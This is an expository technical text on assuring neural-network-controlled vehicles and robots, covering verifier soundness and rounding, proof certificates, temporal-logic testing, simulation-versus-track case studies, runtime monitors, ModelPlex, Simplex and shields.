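The easiest remedy is a safety margin. Engineers could verify robustness to changes of up to 0.1 and claim it only for changes of up to 0.09999. This probably helps with ordinary networks, but Jia and Rinard point out that it guarantees nothing without a proven limit on the rounding error. Their specially designed network can magnify tiny errors ten million times. A wider margin is safer but makes the verifier reject more true properties.

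Running the verifier with exact arithmetic is slow and doesn't solve the problem, because the deployed network still rounds. In 2020, Jia and Rinard knew of no deep-learning library that computed networks exactly. A verifier can instead add a bound on the rounding error to every calculation. These bounds are valid only for a particular way of computing the network, so switching to a faster convolution method or a lower-precision chip would require a new analysis.

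Quantisation restricts a network's weights and neuron values to multiples of fixed steps. If the steps are large enough compared with the possible rounding error, rounding each result to the nearest permitted value removes the error, so the verifier and the vehicle compute the same numbers. However, coarse steps can reduce accuracy, and Jia and Rinard note that researchers have studied robust training much less for quantised networks.

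Engineers can also keep the execution environment constant. Szász and colleagues show that interval bounds are practically sound if the verifier uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding rules as the deployed network. A new chip, library or batch size may then require a new proof. Fixing the order of operations probably also slows the network, because parallel hardware works faster when it can rearrange sums. Szász and colleagues neither built such a verifier nor measured the slowdown. Covering every possible order would avoid these restrictions, but they suspect that finding the order with the largest or smallest result is NP-hard.

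### Bugs in verifiers

A verifier is also a large program that can contain bugs, and a false proof is hard to expose when no other tool finds a counterexample. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every property in a vision-transformer benchmark, but these results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained networks with known counterexamples. They trained each network to give a wrong answer, by a small margin, at a chosen point near the edge of an input box, and the right answer at the points that repeated attacks found during training. They then ran a much stronger search and kept only the planted counterexamples that it missed. This left 206 false properties of 26 small networks, which they mixed with other properties so that verifier developers could not assume that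 every answer was "false".

Any verifier that reports a proof for one of the 206 properties has a bug. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both did so for networks with average pooling, an operation that replaces patches of an image with their averages. Both tools computed bounds with the same library, which assumed that the patches lie side by side without overlapping. The library's developers have since fixed this error. The 2023 version of Marabou reported false proofs for 19 of 20 transformer properties and for all ten properties of another network. Marabou's developers suspected a problem with the same kind of external solver, but Zhou and colleagues could not establish the cause.

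The shared library weakens a common argument for trusting these tools, that several of them agree, because two tools with the same faulty code can give the same wrong answer. SoundnessBench avoids this problem, but it can reveal bugs only in the operations that its networks contain. Kaulen and colleagues included a version in the 2025 competition. The networks built from 3-SAT formulas in the 2026 competition have a similar purpose, since the organisers know which half of the formulas have a solution.

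The tool ACT uses a less demanding check, which runs the network on sample inputs and compares the results with the bounds its verifier calculated. A value outside its bounds reveals a bug, even if nobody knows whether the property is true. But the check is only a test, and ACT still gave wrong answers in the 2026 competition.

### Deciding whether a counterexample is valid

Rounding can also make it unclear whether a counterexample is valid. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by a small tolerance. In the earlier branch-and-bound example, the output,

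y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1),

never exceeds 1 for inputs between 0 and 1, so the property y ≤ 1 is true. But with a small tolerance on the inputs, x₁ = 1.00001 and x₂ = 0 become a permitted choice, and y is 1.00002. A correct proof and an accepted counterexample could therefore exist for the same property.

In 2026, the organisers required inputs to satisfy the constraints exactly. They ran each network in a fixed software environment (ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 on an ordinary processor) and checked its output without tolerance. A counterexample whose output missed the required value by at most 0.0001 still earned the tool its points, but it could not overturn another tool's proof.

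The rule makes decisions repeatable, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run also rounds numbers. Very close to a boundary, a network could satisfy a property in exact arithmetic but violate it in the reference run. A theoretically sound verifier could then lose points for a correct proof about the real-number model.

### Proof certificates

As a more thorough safeguard, the verifier can produce a proof certificate, a record of its reasoning that a separate program can check. For the property y ≤ 1.2 of the same small network, a certificate could list the three cases from the branch-and-bound proof and the inequalities that prove the bound in each. In the case where both ReLUs are active, y = 2x₁ − 1, so the checker only has to double x₁ ≤ 1 and subtract 1 to confirm that y ≤ 1. It must also confirm that the three cases cover every input, but it doesn't have to find the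 cases.

The checker can be much simpler than the verifier, so engineers have far less code to trust. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls direct verification of a mature neural network verifier nearly infeasible. But according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding can affect the check too. Researchers have written a separate checker in Imandra, a language that allows precise arithmetic and a formal proof that the checker is sound.

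Certificates can be extremely large. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) reports that they greatly increase memory use and that verifiers must switch off some optimisations to produce them. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) removed unnecessary steps from certificates. Their best method made certificates 37% to 82% smaller and reduced checking time by 30% to 88%, but verification took 7% to 20% longer.

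Only a handful of verifiers produce certificates, mostly in their own formats. PICID (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard format that an independent checker can read, and it produced valid proofs in the vast majority of cases. Ladner and colleagues call mandatory certificates a long-term goal for the competition. Newer verifiers that give probabilistic guarantees do not yet produce certificates, because checking them would require formalised probability theory.

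A certificate protects against bugs in the verifier. A certificate for the real-number model does not protect against rounding errors in the deployed network, and no certificate can correct a wrong property or a false assumption about the road.

### Sorting claims about learned behaviour

The table sorts typical claims by the strongest support current methods can give. Rewording a claim can change its category. For example, engineers cannot specify "recognises every pedestrian", but they can estimate how often a network's output matches the labels people gave the images.

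| Claim | Category | Conditions or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A network never advises "clear of conflict" within given ranges of distance, direction and speed | Provable | The verifier is sound for the arithmetic that the aircraft uses |
| An image's class stays the same if each colour value changes by at most 8 | Provable for many images and networks | As above; the proof does not show that the class is right |
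| A small learned controller keeps a car out of a set of unsafe states | Provable | Accurate equations of motion and bounds on sensor errors and other road users |
| A network's distance estimate is within 1 metre on 99% of images | Estimable with stated confidence | Independent labelled images from the conditions met in operation |
| An aircraft stays on the taxiway for a given number of steps with a given probability | Estimable with stated confidence | As above, plus an accurate motion model and a justified model of how errors depend on each other |
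| A network recognises every pedestrian in every possible image | Not at present specifiable | No formula defines which images show a pedestrian |
| A language model proposes a sensible plan for any instruction | Not at present specifiable | No formula covers all instructions or defines "sensible" |
| A vehicle responds suitably to situations that nobody has foreseen | Not at present specifiable | Nobody can list the situations or the right responses |

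## Checking the same properties in simulation and on hardware

The same temporal-logic formula can be the goal of a proof and the pass criterion of a test. For example, □(d > 5) means "the distance always stays above 5 metres". To prove it, a verifier has to show that every run of a model satisfies the formula. To test it, a tester records a single run, in a simulator or on a real vehicle, and a program evaluates the formula on the recording. If a run fails under conditions that a proof covers, then the model, an assumption, the verifier or the test set-up must be wrong.

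### How close a run came to failing

A plain verdict treats a car that misses a pedestrian by 10 metres like one that misses by a centimetre. The robustness value of a formula, written ρ, measures the margin. For the condition d > c at one moment, the value is d − c. "Always" takes the smallest value over the run, so

ρ(□(d > c)) = the minimum of d(t) − c over all times t.

Suppose a vehicle is 12, 8 and then 6.5 metres from a wall. These distances exceed 5 metres by 7, 3 and 1.5 metres, so the robustness value of □(d > 5) is 1.5, the smallest of the three.

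"Eventually" takes the largest value instead. For "eventually d ≤ 7", the values on the same run are −5, −1 and 0.5, so the result is 0.5. For two conditions, "and" takes the smaller value and "or" takes the larger. "Not" reverses the sign.

A positive value means that the run satisfies the formula, and a negative value means that the run violates it. If the value is 1.5 metres, every distance in the recording could be wrong by any amount less than 1.5 metres and the vehicle would still have passed. The value is harder to interpret when a formula mixes units. If a car has 1.5 metres to spare on distance and 0.2 metres per second on speed, the combined value is the smaller number, 0.2, even though metres and metres per second can't be compared directly. Engineers therefore have to choose a scale for each quantity.

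### Searching for a run that fails

Falsification is a search for a simulated run with a negative robustness value ρ. The search algorithm chooses simulator settings, runs the simulation, calculates ρ and uses the result to choose the next settings.

In an invented example, a pedestrian steps into the road a few seconds after a car sets off. ρ is 4 when the delay is 6 seconds, 2.5 at 8 seconds and 0.8 at 10 seconds. Because ρ falls as the delay grows, the algorithm tries 11 seconds and finds a violation, with ρ at −0.3. With only pass/fail verdicts, the first three runs would all have been passes, and the algorithm would have had no way to tell which direction to search.

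The search can also stop at settings where every small change increases ρ, and so miss a failure elsewhere.

### What a series of passes establishes

The estimate for a network that gets 3,000 random inputs right also applies to whole runs. If engineers draw 3,000 runs independently and all of them pass, the failure probability is at most about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. The bound for n passing runs is roughly 3/n, so 30 passes support a bound of only 10%, and a bound of one in a million requires 3 million passes.

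The bound applies only to the distribution that the engineers sampled, which may cover only a simulated car on simulated dry roads. Runs from a guided falsification search can't be used to calculate the bound, because the algorithm chooses each run based on earlier ones and deliberately seeks unusual conditions. For the same reason, the share of failures in such a search doesn't estimate how often the vehicle will fail in operation.

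### From a simulated crossing to a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) used simulation to choose which tests to run with a real car. In their scenario, a self-driving car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates in the road and then walks on. They described it in Scenic, a language for defining probability distributions over situations. The program samples three quantities uniformly: the pedestrian's delay before setting off (7 to 15 seconds), the distance walked before hesitating (4 to 7 metres) and the length of the hesitation (1 to 3 seconds).

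The specification, □(dist > 2.5 m), requires the centres of the car and the pedestrian to stay more than 2.5 metres apart at all times. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre. A tool called VerifAI sampled 1,294 cases at random and ran them in a detailed virtual copy of the test track, and about 2% violated the specification. Because the sampling was random, this figure also estimates a failure rate, but only for that simulator and for cases drawn uniformly from the chosen ranges, which may not match how real pedestrians behave.

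Eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario on the track and another half day for about 25 runs, so Fremont and colleagues selected only seven cases to test there. F1 and F2 had failed in simulation. S1 and S2 had passed, and so had all cases with similar settings. M1, M2 and M3 had passed, but cases with similar settings had failed. The car ran Apollo, an open-source driving system that uses neural networks to find obstacles in laser scans, and the pedestrian was a dummy on a motor-driven platform.

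| Case | Minimum distance in simulation | Track runs | Minimum distances on the track | Violations on the track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 m | 4 | 2.06 to 6.19 m | 2 |
| F2 | 1.91 m | 4 | 1.58 to 3.24 m | 3 |
| M1 | 4.05 m | 2 | 7.20 to 7.89 m | 0 |
| M2 | 4.78 m | 5 | 3.40 to 14.38 m | 0 |
| M3 | 5.85 m | 3 | 1.94 to 6.36 m | 1 |
| S1 | 5.45 m | 3 | 2.79 to 8.50 m | 0 |
| S2 | 5.95 m | 2 | 6.36 to 9.00 m | 0 |

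Five of the eight runs of F1 and F2 violated the specification on the track, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. One of the other 15 runs also violated it. If the simulator's verdicts had been unrelated to the track results, the chance of at least five of the six violations falling among those eight runs would have been less than 1%. But eight runs is a small sample, and five violations in eight are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 24% to 91%.

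The largest disagreement was in M3, where the car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian in simulation but came within 1.94 metres on its first track run. The risk was visible in the failures of cases with similar settings, not in M3's own robustness value, which was higher in simulation than S1's. A track crew can't reproduce a pedestrian's timing exactly, so a case is risky if a slightly different one fails.

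The robustness value was also a poor measure of how severe the violations were. The minimum distance was 2.06 metres in the collision, while in a run of F2 the car came within 1.58 metres of the dummy without touching it. This is possible because the distance is measured between centres, which doesn't account for a car being longer than it is wide.

Fremont and colleagues replayed the recordings to look for causes. Before the collision, Apollo had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four runs, the planner kept switching between yielding and overtaking. A perfect perception network would therefore probably have prevented only one of the six violations.

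The study includes no proof, so the mismatch is between the simulator results and the track results. Before the runs, Fremont and colleagues changed the scenario because the equipment could not start the dummy when the car reached a given distance. They used a time delay instead, and a person started the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. They report no correction to the car's software.

### Verified controllers in a real hallway

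*Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) starts with a proof about a model of a small racing car and then tests the physical car. The car drives at up to about 2.4 metres per second through hallways with right-angled turns. A neural network chooses the steering angle using distances from a lidar (a laser scanner). In the model, each laser ray returns the exact distance to the wall in its direction. The specification requires the car to stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls throughout a 7-second run, from any starting point in a strip 20 centimetres wide.

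Verisig, the reachability tool that treats the network and the car as one hybrid system, could handle only a small fraction of the 1,081 rays in a full scan, because each ray may hit different walls and every combination needs its own analysis. With 21 rays, it verified seven of 12 controllers. With 41 rays, it verified one controller on 98 of the 100 pieces of the strip, and with 61 rays it finished none.

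They then drove the car with each of the 12 controllers in a hallway with the modelled dimensions, ten times with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten times with none covered. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall. The table totals the results by how finely they had to divide the starting strip before Verisig succeeded.

| Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, nothing covered |
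|---|---|---|
| Five verified in pieces of 0.5 cm | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Two verified in pieces of 0.2 cm | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Five not verified | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

In the covered hallway, the verified controllers were safe in 64 of 70 runs (91%) and the unverified ones in 45 of 50 (90%). Ivanov and colleagues describe verification as strongly correlated with safe behaviour under these conditions, but the two rates are nearly the same. The results do support the claim that the model describes a hallway without reflections fairly well. The remaining crashes came from lidar faults, which the model excludes. When a surface reflects a ray away, the scanner reports open space where there is a wall.

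With nothing covered, one verified controller crashed in all ten runs. It was one of the two that needed the finer division, which Ivanov and colleagues regard as a sign that a controller reacts strongly to small changes in its input. In these data, the effort needed to verify a controller was more informative than the fact that it was verified. But one training algorithm produced all five controllers that were easier to verify, and another produced the two harder ones, so the algorithm may explain the difference.

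The lidar in the proof did not behave like the lidar in the test, so Ivanov and colleagues corrected the simulation by removing five rays at random near the turn. The simulated cars then crashed in much the same way as the real ones. The controller that had failed in all ten runs was safe in 24% of these simulations. They could not train a controller that tolerated the lidar faults, so the seven proofs still apply only to a hallway without reflections.

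### Three methods and three success rates

Checking one requirement with several methods can reveal mistakes in any of them. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) applies this idea to a robot that hands a table leg to a person. Machine learning was not central to the system. The robot should release the leg once its sensors indicate that the person is looking at it, has a hand on it and is pulling. The main requirement was that at least 95% of handovers succeed, or 60% for a research prototype.

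One study of handovers between a robot and a person modelled both in the probabilistic model checker PRISM, ran the robot's real control code in a simulator, and had ten volunteers attempt ten handovers each.

| Method | First result | Result after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking | 99.9995% | 88.0% |
| Simulation | 80 of 100 | 439 of 500 (87.8%) |
| Experiments | 88 of 100 | not repeated |

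PRISM's first result was correct for the model it was given, but the model had two mistakes. It left out the possibility that the robot drops the leg. It also let the robot take new sensor readings for up to 100 seconds until all of them were favourable, so an occasional wrong reading hardly mattered, even though the failure rates measured in the experiments applied to a whole handover rather than a single reading. In the simulator, by contrast, the robot dropped the leg too often, in about 20% of runs compared with 3 of 100 separate trials on the real robot.

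Webster and colleagues corrected both models to fit the experiments. The last version of the formal model gives

(91/98) × (95/98) × 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 0.880.

The factors are the success rates of the pressure sensor, the location sensor, the grip and the motion-planning software. The first three come from the same 100 handovers that produced the 88%, so the model's result had to be close to 88%. The agreement suggests that the model combines the failures correctly, but it isn't independent evidence for the success rate, which would require predicting the results of new handovers. The conclusion that the robot misses the 95% requirement doesn't depend on the models. If the handovers are independent, 88 successes in 100 give a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 94%, which is entirely below the requirement.

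One of the 500 simulated runs also revealed a fault that nobody had foreseen. The control code crashed because it could not handle cases where the motion-planning module did not respond in time. If the real robot fails this way in 0.2% of handovers, a set of 100 experiments would have an 82% chance of missing the fault.

Other requirements had the same English wording in simulation and in the experiments but were tested differently. "If the human is ready, the robot shall hand over the object" passed in all 446 simulated runs where it applied, but failed in 10 of 98 experiments. In the simulator, "ready" meant that the sensors reported a ready person, while observers in the experiments judged from what the person was actually doing, so only the experimental test can reveal a sensor error.

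A further requirement limits the speed of the robot's hand when it is within 10 centimetres of the person. The simulated hand never came that close, so the simulations recorded no violations but did not test the requirement. Webster and colleagues could see this because they counted how often each requirement applied.

### When the requirement is wrong

In the debris-grasping study, a robotic arm has to grip the nozzle of a spent rocket motor and pull it closer. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) points out that, unlike in the other case studies, the system was almost complete when verification began. In *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal*, Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues (2022) started by describing the system in AADL, which led them to split one piece of software into two components, one that filters the camera's depth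 image and one that chooses where to grip. They then wrote the 20 requirements in FRET.

They used the program verifier Dafny to prove requirements for the two software components, for example that the filtered image is never empty and that the chosen grip has the best score among the candidates. The proofs concern a Dafny translation of the original Python program, with simplified versions of the image-processing libraries that Dafny lacked. To prove that the image is never empty, they also added a rule that returns the unfiltered image if the filter would delete every point. This guarantee applies to the robot only if its own code includes the same rule.

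A tool called ROSMonitoring turned eight requirements into monitors, which checked log files after each run. Three requirements had neither a proof nor a monitor. One was that the target must be motionless before contact, which the engineers ensured by never setting it in motion. A deployed spacecraft would need some way to check that its target is motionless.

All eight monitored requirements held in simulation, but two initially failed on the physical testbed, where two robot arms represented the spacecraft and the debris.

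| Requirement | Problem on the testbed | Revised requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Pull the target 0.3 to 0.5 metres | The arm's safety mode enforced a shorter pull | 0.2 to 0.5 metres |
| Grip with a force of 180 newtons | The gripper's maximum is 180 newtons, which it could not always reach | 100 to 180 newtons |

None of the Dafny proofs concerned forces or distances, so they were not at fault. The simulator and the hardware disagreed, and the engineers changed the requirements. This change is reasonable if the original force was stricter than the task demands, and requiring the gripper's maximum force leaves no tolerance. It would be a serious mistake if the debris needed 180 newtons. Farrell and colleagues based the new force range on experiments. In another run, they deliberately reduced the force to 40 newtons. The target slipped out of the gripper, and the monitors for force and pulling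 distance both reported a violation.

### Carrying a result from the model to the vehicle

Conformance testing measures how closely a real system follows its model. Combined with a robustness value, it can show that a property of the model also holds for the real system. Suppose every run of the model satisfies □(d > 5) with a robustness of at least 1.5, and the real distance d never differs from the modelled one by more than 1 metre. The real distance is then always at least 5.5 metres, so the real vehicle also satisfies the formula.

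Real vehicles may also act slightly earlier or later than the model predicts. The Skorokhod metric allows for this by measuring the worst deviation between two runs in both space and time. The distance is 1 if two vehicles follow the same path with one always a second behind the other, and it is also 1 if their runs match except at a single point, where they are 1 metre apart.

Fremont and colleagues applied the metric to four of their track runs. They re-simulated each run five times, using the pedestrian timings that the equipment had produced on the track. The average distance between the real and simulated paths of the car was between 5 and 11, in metres or seconds. The largest robustness value among the seven simulated cases was 3.45 metres, so no case had a margin wide enough to cover the gap. They conclude that their simulator is not yet accurate enough to provide guarantees for the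 real car. Repeated simulations of the same run also differed from each other by 1 to 4 on average. The simulator is deterministic, so this variation came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator.

Measuring a small gap in a few track runs would not be enough either, because the argument requires a limit on the gap in every run.

A conformance test can also use a model as the standard for correct behaviour. The workshop report by Farrell and colleagues describes a drone that sprays suppressant onto burning buildings. Engineers generate tests by searching a digital model of the drone, then compare the drone's observed behaviour with the model's predictions.

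A specification and a simulator can disagree before any hardware is involved. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved that a car on a single motorway lane avoids collisions for an unlimited time if its controller follows certain rules. When they applied this result to neural network controllers, they found inconsistencies between the case study's written specification and its simulator, highway-env. They corrected the simulator to try to remove these inconsistencies but still found numerous counterexamples, which they attribute to problems in the training environment.

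Zheng and colleagues use "conformance" more broadly, to mean whether the whole system's behaviour satisfies its requirements, contracts and traffic rules. They want testers to record which objects, relations and state changes the tests have exercised, rather than how many neurons. They also recommend tests close to each contract's limits. For the braking car's perception contract, this would mean images on which the error is close to 1 metre, where a small change could invalidate the proof.

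### Test scenarios drafted by language models

Traffic laws and accident reports describe many situations worth testing, but they are written in prose, and a simulator requires exact positions and speeds. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (Ničković, 2026) distinguishes four levels of scenario, from prose to exact values. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, an abstract one expresses it formally, a logical one gives ranges for the parameters, and a concrete one fixes every value. Fremont and colleagues' Scenic program, with its three ranges, is close to a logical scenario, and F1 is a concrete one.

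Language models can help with the first step, translating prose into a formal description. Zheng and colleagues describe two such systems. In TARGET, a language model translates a traffic rule into a small formal language. A program then checks the translation, searches for a suitable route and fills in the parameters, and the vehicle passes the test if it obeys the rule. In SAFE, a language model reads accident reports, including sketches of the road, and extracts the vehicles, their movements and the conditions. The system then builds scenarios that reproduce or vary the crash. Zheng and colleagues recommend returning any failed check to the language model for another attempt, as with generated plans.

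Such checks can reject a scenario that is malformed, physically impossible or inconsistent with known constraints, but they can't establish that the model translated the rule correctly. Suppose the law requires drivers to give way to pedestrians who are waiting at a crossing, and the model's version covers only pedestrians already on it. The scenario is valid and runs without errors, but a car could pass the test and still break the law. Someone has to compare the formal version with the original text, which is why Zheng and colleagues want every generated specification to include a record of its source and assumptions.

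Scenarios from accident reports are also a poor basis for estimating a failure rate. Dangerous situations are far more common in them than in ordinary traffic, so a car that fails 5% of these scenarios may fail much less often on the road. Engineers would have to know how often each situation occurs in the operational design domain to estimate the failure rate on the road, and accident reports don't show this because they leave out journeys without accidents.

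## Monitoring the properties in operation and switching to a fallback

Engineers choose test runs in advance. In operation, a vehicle will meet situations that no test covered, and some may break the assumptions behind a proof. A runtime monitor can detect this, and a verified fallback controller that is simpler than the learned one can then take over.

### From a formula to a monitor

A monitor receives sensor readings one at a time. After each reading, it outputs "violated" if the formula is false however the run continues, "satisfied" if it is true however the run continues, and "undecided" if the outcome still depends on later readings.

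| Formula | Readings so far | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| □(d > 5) | 12, 8, 6.5 | Undecided |
| □(d > 5) | 12, 8, 4.9 | Violated |
| ◇(d ≤ 8) | 12, 10 | Undecided |
| ◇(d ≤ 8) | 12, 8 | Satisfied |
| □(leak → ◇ surface) | Any | Undecided |

A monitor for the last formula can never reach a verdict, because the vehicle might still surface later and another leak could always follow. If the formula requires the vehicle to surface within 60 seconds of a leak, a translation program can turn it into a small state machine with a counter. A leak starts the counter, surfacing resets it, and the monitor reports a violation if the counter passes 60. The state machine stays the same size however long the mission lasts.

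Formulas about the past are even easier to monitor, because the monitor can evaluate them at every moment. The formula φ S ψ ("φ since ψ") is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and φ S ψ was true at the previous reading, so the monitor has to store only one true-or-false value, not the whole recording.

NASA uses a language called Copilot to write monitors for experimental drones and rovers. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a thermostat that averages the last five temperatures and calls a function to turn on the heating if the average falls below 18 °C. Copilot rejects any program that refers to future readings or needs an unlimited history, so it can translate the programs it accepts into C code that uses a fixed amount of memory. The thermostat, for example, overwrites the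 oldest of its five temperatures with the newest at each step.

### Monitoring a proof's assumptions with ModelPlex

A monitor for a safety property reports a violation only when the vehicle is already unsafe. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) proposes monitoring whether the system still behaves like the model in its safety proof, which can give an earlier warning.

Their example is a water tank that must not overflow. Let x be the water level, m the maximum level, f the flow into the tank and ε the longest time between two decisions. The verified model allows the controller to choose any flow with

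−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε.

Suppose a tank holds 100 litres and contains 99.4, and the controller sets a new flow at least once a second. The largest permitted flow is then 0.6 litres per second. If a faulty controller commands 0.9, the tank will overflow within a second, even though the level is safe at the time of the command. A monitor for the permitted flow can reject the command before any water moves, whereas one for the safety property 0 ≤ x ≤ m would react too late.

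ModelPlex derives such conditions from the model automatically. Let α be one cycle of the verified model, x the state before the cycle and x⁺ the state after it. The formula

⟨α⟩(x = x⁺)

means that at least one run of α leads from the first state to the second. A vehicle's computer can't evaluate this formula quickly, because α contains free choices and differential equations. A theorem prover therefore eliminates them before deployment. It replaces the free choice of flow with the limits above, and it replaces the differential equation x′ = f, where x is the water level, with its solution. For the tank, this gives

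−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε, x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺, x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε,

where t⁺ is the time since the last decision. The prover also shows that these conditions imply the original formula, so the safety proof covers every cycle that satisfies them. During operation, the monitor only has to insert the measured values.

ModelPlex produces three monitors, which run at different points in the control cycle.

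| Monitor | Question | Time of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | Does the verified model allow this command? | Before the command takes effect |
| Prediction monitor | Will the next state be safe even if the physics deviates from the model by a stated amount? | Before the command takes effect |
| Model monitor | Could the model have produced the change that the sensors measured? | After the next reading |

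The model monitor needs some tolerance because no real tank satisfies x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺ exactly. If the real flow can exceed the commanded one by 0.1 litres per second, the prediction monitor lowers the limit in the example from 0.6 to 0.5. The tank then stays safe until the next reading, even if the model monitor then detects a deviation. The bound on the deviation is an assumption, and Mitsch and Platzer point out that no guarantee is possible without one.

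*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) applied these monitors to a small robot that drives at up to 25 centimetres per second. The controller monitor lets the robot keep driving only if the distance to the nearest obstacle is at least the maximum speed times the longest control cycle, here 25 cm/s × 0.22 s = 5.5 cm. Otherwise the robot must stop. In one experiment, a deliberately faulty controller switched to full speed near an obstacle. The fallback took over when the robot was about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 centimetres from it.

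The proof assumes that obstacles don't drive into the robot. Bohrer and colleagues simulated an obstacle that did, and the monitor detected that the model no longer applied. The fallback, which was then only a best effort, kept the simulated robot safe according to their text, but the caption of their plot mentions a collision caused by the surroundings.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture combines a learned controller, a monitor, a fallback controller and a switch. The learned controller normally drives the vehicle. At fixed intervals, the monitor checks whether the fallback could still keep the vehicle safe if it took over at the next check instead of now. If not, the switch gives the fallback control immediately.

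Let R be a set of safe states in which the fallback can keep the vehicle indefinitely. The learned controller may act for another interval only if every state the vehicle could reach during that interval lies in R. A vehicle that starts in R therefore never leaves it. The proof needs only physical limits on what the neural network's commands can do, and no property of the network itself.

Suppose a car drives at 10 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. It can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared and brake at 5, and the monitor checks it every 0.1 seconds. The worst thing the learned controller can do before the next check is accelerate for the whole interval:

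1. The car travels 10 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 1.01 metres.
2. Its speed rises to 10.2 metres per second.
3. Full braking then takes 10.2²/(2 × 5) = 10.40 metres.

The total is 11.41 metres, so the fallback must brake once the gap falls below about 11.4 metres. This is the same limit as in the stop-sign model, but a monitor now enforces it whatever the learned controller does. The threshold depends strongly on the conditions:

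| Change | Brake below |
|---|---|
| None | 11.4 m |
| The measured distance can be 1 metre too large | 12.4 m |
| The brakes respond after 0.2 seconds | 13.5 m |
| The monitor checks every 0.5 seconds | 17.4 m |
| A wet road limits braking to 3 metres per second squared | 18.4 m |

Teuber and colleagues also use a control envelope, but they prove before deployment that a network stays within it. Simplex enforces the envelope during operation, so it also works with a network too large to verify. However, engineers have to verify the monitor, the switch and the fallback, and make sure that the sensors are accurate enough. They also need a rule for returning control to the network. If the network regains control as soon as the gap exceeds 11.4 metres, the two controllers may alternate rapidly, so engineers usually require an additional margin.

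### Shields

A shield checks each action that the learned controller proposes and replaces only the unsafe ones, instead of handing control to a fallback.

Suppose the gap is 11.2 metres. The Simplex rule above brakes because the learned controller might accelerate. A shield instead checks the action the controller proposes. Accelerating requires 11.41 metres, so the shield blocks it. Holding the speed requires 11 metres (1 of travel and 10 of braking), so the shield allows it. The learned controller remains in charge and proposes another action a tenth of a second later.

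A shield therefore interferes less, but it requires working out which actions are safe in every state. For a small model with a few actions, a program can calculate this in advance and store the results in a table. For continuous motion, the shield needs a formula, such as the one in ModelPlex's controller monitor. Engineers can also use a shield during training, as Fulton and colleagues did with FOSSIL, so that the learning program never takes an action that is unsafe according to the model.

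A shield for a safety property doesn't guarantee progress. If a delivery robot's network keeps outputting commands that would drive it into a wall, the shield can block every command, but the robot may never reach its destination. Simplex has the same weakness if its fallback only stops the vehicle.

### Collins Aerospace's taxiing aircraft

The Collins demonstration on a taxiway uses an architecture of the Simplex type, in which monitors estimate the aircraft's offset from the centre line without using the neural network. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes three of them:

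- The GPS monitor adds up velocity measurements and is the preferred source.
- The computer-vision monitor looks for the line with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over if GPS is unavailable or has a larger error, and it also corrects the GPS position.
- The inertial monitor adds up acceleration measurements and serves when the other two are unavailable.

The system then commands normal speed, slow speed or a halt, depending on where the aircraft is and where it would stop if it braked. Driving slowly shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, which helps avoid unnecessary stops that can block a runway. Another monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the training data, which helps determine when to resume after an intervention.

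To provoke errors, the engineers trained one network only on morning images and ran it at 16:00. They trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases, the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Cofer presents individual runs and gives no failure rates, so the demonstration shows that the mechanism can work but leaves its reliability unknown.

TaxiNet's guard checks for suspicious neuron values inside the network. The Collins monitors track the aircraft's position, so they can respond to a dangerous drift whatever caused it, but they still depend on data about the accuracy of GPS and the other sensors. The formal evidence covers other parts of the system. Engineers checked the component contracts with AGREE, and tools used formal specifications to generate the programs that select a monitor and choose a speed command, along with proofs that these programs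 are correct.

### A flight test with a second aircraft

Collins then flight-tested a neural network for avoiding other aircraft. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes the system, in which the network and a conventional backup planner each propose a route. A selector predicts the other aircraft's path and the aircraft's own path under both plans, checks whether each plan keeps the two aircraft far enough apart, and chooses one. The demonstration included ordinary encounters from different directions, a moving weather cell and a deliberately defective network.

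Cofer does not report the number of encounters or how often the selector rejected the network's plan. He does report an analysis with Marabou, the neural network verifier. It showed that the network always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

The selector protects against such a fault if it predicts the intruder's path correctly. It also checks each plan only over a limited time horizon, so a plan that passes can still lead to a conflict later. In one demonstration, the system therefore replanned to extend the horizon.

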